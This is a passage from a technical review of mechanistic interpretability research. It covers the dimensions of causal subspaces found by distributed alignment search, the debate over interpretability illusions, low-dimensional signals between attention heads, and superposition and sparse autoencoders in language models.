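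### Small subspaces and large ones

The number of values a variable can take explains much of the range in subspace sizes. If each value adds a fixed vector to the activation, regardless of context, the differences between the $m$ vectors span at most $m-1$ dimensions. A choice between a real and a painted colour has two values, so one dimension is enough. The sum of three numbers from 1 to 10 has 28 possible values and needs at most 27 dimensions, less than half the smallest size that Pîslar and colleagues tried. Xu and colleagues drew their words from a set of 1,854 concepts, which could take up as many as 1,853 dimensions.

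This limit applies to a model of any width, whatever the rank of its attention outputs. One would expect a two-valued variable to have a one-dimensional subspace even if attention layers wrote evenly in every direction. Two-valued variables that need more than one dimension are surprising, because the fixed-vector assumption must fail for them.

The assumption partly fails for mental spaces. Steele and colleagues trained subspaces on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied them unchanged to others, such as beliefs and statements about the past. They scored transfer on a scale where 0 matches a random subspace and 1 means as much control as on the original kind of context. Four-dimensional subspaces scored 0.79 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.82 on Pythia-2.8b. Cutting them to two dimensions lowered the scores by 0.14 and 0.22, though on Falcon3-3B two dimensions did at least as well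 as four. On the first two models, one direction can switch between reality and one kind of context, but a subspace that works for several kinds needs about four dimensions.

Causal subspaces may also be small because little varies in the experiments used to find them. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse tasks that differ along only a few underlying coordinates, although the inputs have many more. In the simple regression models they use to stand in for in-context learning, the prediction splits exactly into a regression on those coordinates and an error term from everything outside them. They infer that information about the task should be concentrated in a small subspace of the activations. On this account, prompts that share a template and differ in one detail should produce a small subspace, while prompts about 1,854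 different objects, which differ in many ways, should produce a large one.

The result also depends on what the test requires. For the full sum, the right answer after a swap is the source's answer. Copying the entire residual stream would pass, so the test doesn't require the subspace to be small or specific. Pîslar and colleagues call the full-sum hypothesis trivial, and it scored 100% even in the first layers, where the model still held the three numbers separately. The sum of the first two numbers is a harder test because the third number has to stay in place, and no partial sum reached 100% accuracy in the middle layers.

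A subspace that is sufficient for one output may not be sufficient for another. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour always did so but never changed the person. A second subspace, trained to change the person, always did so and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The two subspaces were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.11 between their principal directions. These results come from a single seed, and the separation was less clean on Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases. Still, changing both the colour and its consequences would require more dimensions than changing either alone.

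Keeping only the subspace is a much stricter test than swapping it, because in a swap the other dimensions still supply the grammar, the answer format and everything else the two runs share. Xu and colleagues also erased everything outside their 1,180 dimensions, and Llama-3.1-70B still performed almost as well at most of the layers they tested. Smaller subspaces preserved less of the performance. The single direction for real and painted colours would be expected to fail this test. The loss-recovery test for attention outputs is also of this stricter kind, because it discards the remaining dimensions.

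The opposite operation erases the subspace and keeps the rest. In Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the log-probability of the correct word by a little over 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts its probability to roughly a third of its original value. The model can therefore still reach the answer another way, and even 1,180 dimensions don't contain all the relevant information.

### The same task in models of different sizes

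If low-rank attention outputs kept causal subspaces small, one might expect the subspaces to grow along with the effective rank of attention outputs, which is larger in wider models. Testing this requires the same task and the same method at several widths. Xu and colleagues come closest, with six models:

| Model | Width | Subspace size | Share of width | Layers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% | 5 |
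| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 1,245 | 30% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% | 42 |

The subspace that the layers share gets slightly smaller as the models get wider, even though covering 95% of the variance in a layer's activations takes more principal components in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones. This fits the idea that the task determines the size of the shared subspace, since the concepts were the same for every model.

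Some of the decline in the last column may occur because Xu and colleagues compared more layers in the larger models. A direction has to meet a stricter standard to be shared by 42 layers than by five.

The figure for Qwen2.5-3B is also doubtful as a causal measure, because random subspaces of the same size often affected the model as much as the selected one, or more. Swapping a random subspace of 1,537 out of 2,048 dimensions moves every coordinate three quarters of the way to the source on average, which is enough to change many answers. A successful swap of this size is therefore weak evidence of which directions matter.

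Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, ran Boundless DAS on one task in three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model family. A typical text refers to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and the model must supply the technician's pronoun. The model might retrieve the pronoun stated for the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun or rely on a stereotype. For retrieval, the best interchange accuracy in a search across layers was 78% with one billion parameters, 94% with seven billion and 62% with thirteen billion. For the stereotype mechanism, it rose with model size, from 60% to 67% to 76%. The paper does not report the sizes of the learned subspaces, so the comparison shows how well a linear subspace fits each mechanism at each scale, but not whether its dimension changes.

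## When the reported size of a causal subspace misleads

The $k$ a study reports is the size of a subspace that worked in one search. The mediator dimension may be smaller if the subspace includes directions the swap didn't need, or larger if the test prompts varied too little. Swapping at a site where the model doesn't normally carry the variable can also change the output, and in that case $k$ is not the dimension of anything the model uses.

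### Too large

When a researcher searches only at $k = 256$, success doesn't rule out a smaller subspace. Suppose ten dimensions are enough to transfer the variable. The search can find those ten and fill the other 246 with directions along which the base and source runs agree. These directions contribute nothing, because the swap adds only the differences between the two runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, expect high-dimensional activations to contain such directions for most variables.

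Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name, and the variable is whether that name was introduced first or second. In the residual stream of the last token after layer 8 (counting from zero), a one-dimensional subspace flipped the answer in 75% of test cases, and a 100-dimensional subspace flipped it in 89%. Testing only 100 dimensions would not have shown that one is enough to flip most answers.

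A failed search at a small $k$ is weaker evidence than a successful one, since gradient descent can miss a subspace that exists.

The search for the carry digit chose about 2,100 of 4,096 dimensions, but it gives no upper bound on the size of the causal subspace because swapping those dimensions rarely produced the right answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton paired additions so that changing the carry into one column should change a single digit of the answer. He trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 such pairs for each of two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap gave the right answer once (1.6%) for the earlier checkpoint and eight times (12.5%) for the later one. In the earlier checkpoint, it changed some other digit in 37.5% of cases, far more often than it changed the target digit.

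If no boundary position transfers the carry, the training loss does little to favour one size over another. The final size may then depend more on the optimisation than on the model.

Dalton also copied the entire residual stream of the eight tokens before the relevant column, at layer 27. This didn't produce the complete predicted answer in any of the 64 test pairs either. But linear probes recovered the incoming carry from the last prompt token with 71% to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. The model may spread the carry over more tokens or layers than these interventions covered, or encode it nonlinearly. Dalton warns that the failed interventions don't show that the carry information is absent.

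### Too small

A search on one template has to handle only variation within that template. Suppose a model marks the plural along one direction in questions and along a perpendicular direction in statements. A search on questions alone would find $k = 1$, and the swap would fail on statements. A search on both would need two dimensions. The colour experiments of Steele and colleagues fit this pattern, since one direction was enough for one kind of context, but about four were needed for transfer to several kinds.

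Small training sets can also produce directions that work mainly on the examples used to find them. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names and a fixed template, the swaps had a much larger effect on those sentences than on sentences with the full range of names and templates.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

Take two coordinates of an activation. The first is −1 for the base input and 1 for the source input, but nothing later in the network reads it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant. Swapping the first coordinate has no effect on the output, and swapping the second only replaces 0 with 0. A swap along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

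$$h' = h_b + vv^\top(h_s - h_b) = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs differ only along the first coordinate, but the swap sets the second to 1, a value it never takes in a normal run. Later layers respond to that value, which changes the output. Swapping the other diagonal as well would copy the whole plane from the source and remove the effect.

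MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden values of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the name task. They measured how far each swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the swap reversed which name scored higher.

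| What they swapped at the last token | Reduction in score gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP's hidden values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
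| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, while the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect when they calculated the swap's effect using random weights in place of the MLP's. The existence of such a direction therefore depends more on the MLP's location in the model than on what the MLP has learned.

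Larger subspaces can also mislead. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP reduced the gap by 62% and flipped 13% of answers. When the researchers split every direction into its disconnected and connected parts and swapped all the parts separately, those figures fell to 17% and 2%.

A similar problem could arise in the concatenated head outputs $Z$, because the output projection maps some directions nearly to zero. A subspace search could combine one of these directions with another along which the head outputs hardly vary. The problem is less likely in the residual stream, where most of the subspace sizes in the previous section were measured. In the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found no direction to which all later components are insensitive.

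### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effect as an ordinary fact about geometry. Activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and these need not be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore. A direction that the model really uses can therefore have a disconnected part, and they argue that testing the direction by removing that part can reject good explanations.

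Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the input, and swapping it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two coordinates, which changes the activation to $(3, 2, 1)$, also gives 5. Wu and colleagues split the third coordinate's direction into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along the remainder gives only 1.8, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine seems to fail the test.

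The figure of 1.8, however, depends on the choice of scale. The remainder is about 0.45 long, but the swap formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap. The diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because the output in this network depends on only one direction and every remainder points along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Wu and colleagues say the original code does rescale, so this objection doesn't affect the GPT-2 measurements.

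Their criticism of the size of the effect is more damaging. GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right, so they treat a swap that flips 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the score gap can halve without changing any answers, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, and that three shifts of this size together would reverse the answer. But to count for the mediator dimension, a swap must transfer the variable, and swapping the MLP direction does not.

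Makelov and colleagues changed answers more successfully in a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT2-XL. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues object to. Neither experiment shows a dormant-pathway direction that reaches high interchange accuracy on new prompts.

The two groups still disagree about what the MLP contains. It could play no part in the task, or it could hold two subspaces whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation less plausible, partly because they found such directions even with random weights. They also concede that nobody has settled what counts as the true explanation, and that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the diagonal the direction that carries the input. Calling the MLP direction illusory therefore assumes that MLPs and attention heads are the right units of explanation.

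### Several explanations for the same swaps

More than one explanation of the same network can reach perfect interchange accuracy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute this by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, or by checking for each input whether it alone is true. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network, and each reached 100% interchange accuracy at several different sets of neurons.

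Because this network has only four possible inputs, few swaps could distinguish the candidates. Language models accept far more inputs, but a study that uses a single template loses much of that advantage.

Having several subspaces doesn't by itself make $k$ ambiguous. If two different directions each transfer a variable, its mediator dimension is still 1, although the choice between them matters when asking whether attention writes to the chosen direction. Competing algorithms are a bigger problem because their variables differ and may need different numbers of dimensions.

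The ambiguity becomes total if the search can use any invertible function instead of a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply such a function to both activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then undo the function. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, this search can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. In effect, the function can act as a lookup table from the inputs to an activation that produces the required output.

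In practice, too, flexible functions can fit untrained models. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear functions on the name task and reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, a rotation reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training. The nonlinear functions did poorly when the test sentences used names absent from training.

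An unrestricted function could also pack any variable with finitely many values into one coordinate, so every $k$ would be 1. Allowing only rotations makes $k$ meaningful, but it assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. This restriction suits a comparison with effective rank, which also counts linear directions.

### Checks for a credible $k$

Test prompts should differ from training prompts in both wording and content. For the name task, Makelov and colleagues trained on two sentence templates, tested on a third, and used separate names, objects and places for each. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear functions failed only when the names were new, so holding out some pairs alone would not have exposed this weakness.

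A random subspace of the same size is a lenient control when $k$ is small, because swapping it hardly moves the activation. Dalton used a stricter control to test the carry direction from a probe. He moved the activation the same distance along three random directions perpendicular to the carry direction, and the carry direction did no better. Running the whole search on a randomly initialised copy of the model would test whether the search can produce a spurious result.

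A sweep over $k$ should use more than one random seed and an accuracy threshold chosen in advance, and the results should include the accuracy at the next smaller size. If accuracy rises gradually with size, $k$ depends largely on the threshold.

Swaps test only whether a subspace is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, a researcher can erase it by setting the activation's component in that subspace to its average, then compare the damage with the damage from erasing a random subspace. If the swap works but the erasure does no harm, the model probably has another route to the answer, and $k$ may be the size of only one of several copies. Searching again after the erasure could reveal the others.

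A dormant-pathway direction can pass both tests. In the toy network, an input of 5 gives the hidden activation $(5, 0, 5)$. If the inputs average zero, erasing the diagonal of the first two coordinates leaves $(2.5, -2.5, 5)$ and an output of 0. Erasing the third coordinate also gives an output of 0, but erasing both of the first two coordinates leaves the output at 5. Researchers therefore also need to swap or erase the whole component that contains the subspace. Makelov and colleagues did this by swapping all the MLP's hidden values, which flipped no answers.

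## How attention heads pass information through a few directions

Distributed alignment search finds a variable's subspace by learning which directions to swap in the residual stream. We can also look for the subspace in the weights of attention heads, because each head reads and writes only along directions set by its matrices. These matrices also limit how many dimensions a signal between heads can have.

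### The limit on a signal between two heads

Suppose head $a$ adds the vector $zW_a^O$ to a token's stream vector $x$, where $z$ is the head's result, a row of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers. Head $b$, in a later layer, multiplies the stream by its query matrix. Leaving aside the rescaling before each layer, its query is

$$(x + zW_a^O)\,W_b^Q = xW_b^Q + z\,(W_a^O W_b^Q).$$

The matrix in the last bracket is only $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$, so head $a$'s direct effect on this query has at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. That is 64 in GPT-2 small (width 768) and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B (width 4,096). The same limit applies to its direct effect on head $b$'s keys or values. If the directions that head $a$ writes and head $b$ reads overlap in only one dimension, head $b$ receives a one-dimensional signal from head $a$.

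Wider models usually have more heads rather than much larger ones, so this limit hardly grows with width. It would also hold if the attention output filled every dimension of the residual stream, so signals between heads can be low-dimensional even without low-rank attention outputs. However, 128 dimensions is still far more than the one to four of a typical causal subspace.

The limit applies to a single pair of heads. Different heads in a layer read different subspaces, which together may cover the whole residual stream. An MLP layer between the two heads can also transform the signal nonlinearly, and the result can span more than $d_{\text{head}}$ directions.

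### Finding the shared directions in the weights

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such signals in GPT-2 small, using the same name task as Makelov and colleagues. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a "mover" head copies the recipient's name, Mary, to the output. Four "inhibition" heads in earlier layers turn the mover head's attention away from the repeated name, John.

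Let $A = W^VW^O$ be an inhibition head's value-output matrix and $B = W^Q(W^K)^\top$ the mover head's query-key matrix. Both are $d \times d$ with rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. The composition score measures how strongly the second head responds to what the first one writes:

$$C(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB\rVert_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}.$$

The score was mostly noise when applied to whole matrices, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split $A$ into 64 rank-one parts, each of which writes along a single direction, and scored the parts separately.

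The squared score of the whole matrix is a weighted average of the squared scores of its parts, so a single strong connection can barely raise the overall score. For example, if one of 64 equally weighted parts scores 0.2 and the other 63 score 0.04, the whole matrix scores 0.047. It would score 0.04 if all 64 parts scored 0.04.

In one inhibition head, the best-matched part scored five standard deviations above the average. Another head, which detects repeated tokens, passed information to the inhibition heads mainly through two parts. But no part stood out in a third case, where one head's output feeds the keys of an "induction" head, which continues repeated sequences. So even in GPT-2 small, heads don't always pass information through narrow channels.

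Merullo and colleagues then intervened on the inhibition directions and measured how much more attention the mover head gave to the recipient's name than to the first mention of the other name. Deleting the best-matched part of one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though for one of the four heads the deletion had little effect. Keeping only the best-matched part of each head lowered the difference from 0.7 to 0.3, so one direction per head preserves a little under half of the effect. Keeping only the part with the largest singular value left a difference of 0.04, which shows that the best-matched directions are not the ones the heads write most strongly.

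When a head's whole output was replaced with a multiple of its inhibition direction, the sign of the multiple determined which name the mover head attended to less. One sign turned its attention away from the first name in the sentence and the other from the second, regardless of which name the prompt repeated. The direction therefore encodes a name's position rather than the name itself.

Swapping the inhibition directions between closely matched prompts reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 97.5% and flipped 35% of answers. Makelov and colleagues flipped 75% of answers with one learned direction in the residual stream, where the contributions of all heads add up. The inhibition directions are a major route for the variable, but swapping them doesn't reliably transfer it.

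Directing attention within a longer list takes more dimensions. In another experiment, the prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one, and GPT-2 had to supply the missing one. Moving along one inhibition direction could shift the mover head's attention only to the first or last object, while moving within the space spanned by three directions could shift it to any object. Each position in the list had a separate region in that space. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up.

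Setting the activations to values in a suitable region raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the result shows that later layers can use the space but doesn't show that GPT-2 can find the right region unaided. It also shows that $m$ values don't always need the $m-1$ dimensions that fixed vectors can take up. Several positions can share three dimensions, but they become harder to tell apart as more are added.

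The same kind of comparison can connect a subspace found by swaps to particular heads. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* measures how strongly each head reads from a causal subspace by projecting the head's query weights onto it and taking the length of the result. The heads that read most strongly were in the later layers, consistent with the swap results.

### An attention score as a sum of terms

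The singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix is

$$W^Q(W^K)^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

Before the scaling and the softmax, the score that token $t$ gives to token $j$ is then

$$s_{tj} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\,(x_t\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k).$$

The query directions $u_k$ and the key directions $v_k$ generally differ, as *SVD-Attention* (2026) points out, so a head can match one feature with a different one.

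For example, a head might have three dimensions, with $\sigma_k = 2$ for each. The current token has components of 3, 0.1 and 0.2 along the query directions, and an earlier token has components of 2, 0.3 and −0.1 along the key directions. Multiplying each pair of components by $\sigma_k$ gives terms of 12, 0.06 and −0.04. The first term makes up almost all of the score, even though the matrix weights all three directions equally.

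A large component on the query side has no effect without a matching component on the key side. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of a query matrix that responded strongly to some forms of "to be" but didn't affect the model's output on many of those tokens. They infer that this part matters only when the earlier text contains something that activates a matching part of the key matrix.

A term that is equal for every earlier token also has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Franco and Crovella therefore analyse how far a score exceeds the average of the others in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). They reported earlier that heads in GPT-2 small often communicate through features that involve only a few singular vectors (*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, 2024).

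Franco and Crovella's 2025 work adds a causal definition. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components writing to it, without which the attention would not have happened. According to their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they first select the fewest singular directions whose terms add up to the excess score, then the fewest components that account for those terms. The subspaces consistently had very few dimensions. Intervening on the signals changed the models' performance but barely changed the direction of the stream vectors.

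This count can miss active directions because negative terms can cancel positive ones. If the terms are 5, 4 and −4, the first alone equals the total of 5, although the other two are nearly as large in magnitude.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, where each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. They estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then remove the strongest candidates until the weight falls below a threshold. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most signals used a single singular direction. The procedure favours small signals because it starts from one-dimensional candidates and stops as soon as the attention has dropped. Still, removing some signals often had a measurable effect on the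 name task, even though the stream vectors before and after removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

A whole computation uses many such signals. Tracing one prompt of the name task found an average of 154 signals among 85 components in GPT-2 small, and 215 signals in Gemma-2-2B. The earlier version of the method, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, found about 7,100 in Gemma-2-2B. The count therefore depends heavily on the method, and the fact that a signal is one-dimensional is weak evidence about how many directions the model needs for the task.

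Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside single heads. They gave every singular direction $i$ in the attention heads and MLP layers a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

The first term penalises changes from the model's original predictions $p$, and the second penalises every direction that stays in use. On the name task and two others, a sparse set of directions closely reproduced the original behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues also found that heads known for a single function, such as the mover heads, contain several directions with different functions.

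In the value-output and MLP matrices, a direction with a low mask weight gets its input from an altered prompt instead of being removed. A sparse mask, like a DAS swap, therefore shows that only a few directions distinguish the prompts, but the head may need more to function.

### Small on one text, large in the weights

So few terms might matter because training concentrates the query-key matrix in a few directions, or because each text uses only a few of the matrix's many directions. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Wonsuk Lee tested these explanations by measuring the matrix and the scores separately in five models. For each head, Lee computed the scores between all pairs of tokens in 256-token passages from five books and subtracted each row's average. The table gives the number of singular components needed for 90% of the variance, as a median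 over heads.

| Model | $d_{\text{head}}$ | Query-key matrix | Scores on one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

The preprint exaggerates when it calls the spectrum of the learned matrices flat, because perfectly equal singular values would require 58 components out of 64, or 116 out of 128. But the singular values are still far too even to explain why 2 to 11 components are enough to account for the scores, so most of the reduction must come from the text and the activations it produces. Similarly, one term dominated in the three-dimensional example above even though the matrix's singular values were all equal.

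Pooled data suggest that different texts use different directions, rather than all using the same few and leaving the rest of the matrix idle. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a survey, reports that in several models with 128 dimensions per head, keys from large collections of text need about 80 dimensions for 90% of their variance. The gap between about 80 and about 10 fits this explanation, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and the variance of keys is not the variance of scores.

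The figure of 80 comes from *Loki* (2024), which introduces a method for faster attention. *Loki* also found that values have a considerably higher dimension than queries and keys, close to the maximum. A head writes an average of values, so low-dimensional scores don't imply that it writes in few directions.

Ten components are also not enough to reproduce the attention weights closely. Lee reports that keeping only the top ten moved a median of roughly 16% to 23% of a token's attention weight to other tokens, and that keeping 40 still moved 3% to 7%. The low number of strong components may be partly due to a single unusual token. If nearly every token in a text gives the first token an exceptionally high score, that alone produces one strong component. Lee did not test for this, but in GPT-2 the first component holds 72% of the variance.

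### Three dimensions for four letters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023), an older study of a much larger model, shows how a task can determine the number of directions. It examined Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. Certain heads attend from the last token to the label of the correct answer and copy that letter to the output.

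The researchers collected these heads' queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages and kept the top three singular directions of each head's 128 dimensions. These three directions held only about 65% to 80% of the variance, but patching in the attention computed from them worked as well as patching in the full version. The variance in the remaining directions therefore made no difference to this choice.

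For four labels, the $m-1$ limit on fixed vectors is three dimensions. In the head that the researchers plotted, the keys formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The limit of three therefore depends on the number of options, and a test with ten options might have needed more dimensions.

When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional subspace recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Part of the subspace seems to encode a label's place in the list, and part seems to depend on the usual letters.

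### Other writers and other tasks

MLP layers also write information that later heads read. In Chinchilla, many early and middle MLP layers write the information at the label positions that the letter heads then copy. MLP layers also made up 13 of the 45 components with the largest direct effects on the answer.

An MLP layer's output isn't limited to $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, although a single head's query can read only $d_{\text{head}}$ of them. The traces by Franco and colleagues include signals from MLP layers but don't follow those signals back to their causes, so they may miss a part of the computation where the variable has a different dimension.

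Several heads can also write the same variable. For the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", Franco and colleagues found four heads that each added the same feature to the token "Kelly". A language model described the feature as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Such descriptions are tentative; only 31% to 63% of signals, depending on the model, passed a test of whether their descriptions fitted. If all four heads write along one direction, the variable still has one dimension in the residual stream, but swapping a single head's output might not transfer it. When heads in the same layer share a direction, the overlap also helps lower the rank of the summed attention output.

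A head can use other directions when the task changes only slightly. The mover head that Merullo and colleagues studied also handles prompts in which the recipient's name comes first, but the signal it receives there at the same token is very different, and the two signals have a negative cosine similarity. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese involves many of the same heads, but the signals between them often differ by language. An experiment on one template in one language can therefore find a one-dimensional channel in a head that uses many other directions for other templates or languages.

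## How many features and causal directions one layer holds

The mover head in GPT-2 small receives different signals for different templates, so a layer that serves many tasks needs many directions in total. An attention output with an effective rank of about 2,500 can carry more than 2,500 variables, because rank limits only how many directions can be perpendicular to one another. A plane, for example, contains infinitely many one-dimensional subspaces, and a model can use more than two of them.

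### More features than dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of features, which far outnumber the dimensions. Each feature is zero on most inputs and has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. The paper also proposes a version in which one feature can span several dimensions. For example, a feature for the month could arrange the twelve months in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

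Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120° apart. The dot product of any two of their unit vectors, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, is then −½. The activation is the sum of the active features' vectors, and later layers score each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's vector. If one feature is active, it scores 1 and the others score −½. If two are active, they score ½ each and the third scores −1. Any cut-off between 0 and ½ identifies the active features in both cases. But if all three are active, their vectors add up to zero, which is the same activation as when none is active. The plane can hold three features only because they are rarely all active together.

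Such features interfere with one another. Raising the first feature's score by 1 lowers each of the other two by ½. The interference is much smaller in thousands of dimensions, because two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If 64 features are active with strength 1 in random directions, their interference with any other feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.16 in 2,500 dimensions, compared with 0.125 in all 4,096.

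*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds how many features can share a space when later layers read each one with a dot product. They assume that at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and that each dot product must match its feature's value to within a fixed error for every allowed combination of values. They prove that a width of order $k^2\log m is enough and that order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ is necessary. Because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width for a fixed $k$.

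In this account, a lower rank reduces how many features the space can hold or how many can be active at once, but the space can still hold more features than it has dimensions. If $d = Ck^2\log m$ held exactly, reducing $d$ from 4,096 to 2,500 would cut the possible features from a million to about 4,600 with the same number $k$ active at once. Alternatively, the space could keep all million features if about 22% fewer were active at once.

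Garg and colleagues also show that features don't need perpendicular directions, as long as each feature's read direction is nearly perpendicular to the others' write directions. For example, a model could write "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), then read them with (1, −1) and (0, 1). Each read direction gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. Distributed alignment search reads and writes along the same directions, so swapping along (1, 0) changes "cat" by the right amount only if "happy" is the same in both runs.

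### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such features from activations alone. Wang and colleagues use a type that allows exactly $k$ active features per token:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d z + b_d.$$

The encoder $W_e$ gives every feature a score for the activation $x$, and TopK sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero. The decoder $W_d$ adds up the directions of the remaining features, weighted by their scores, to produce the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. The usual dictionary in these experiments has 32,768 features, eight times the width of Llama-3.1-8B.

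In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the concatenated head outputs $Z$. Each feature direction splits into one slice per head, and the lengths of the slices show which heads write the feature. In GPT-2 small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active per token, depending on the layer, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled. They estimate that at least 90% of the model's 144 heads have several unrelated roles.

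In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that work the same way for different words. The one for "board" becomes active when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text, and it raises the probability of "board" as the next token. A few heads can thus write hundreds of features, each specific enough to describe in a sentence.

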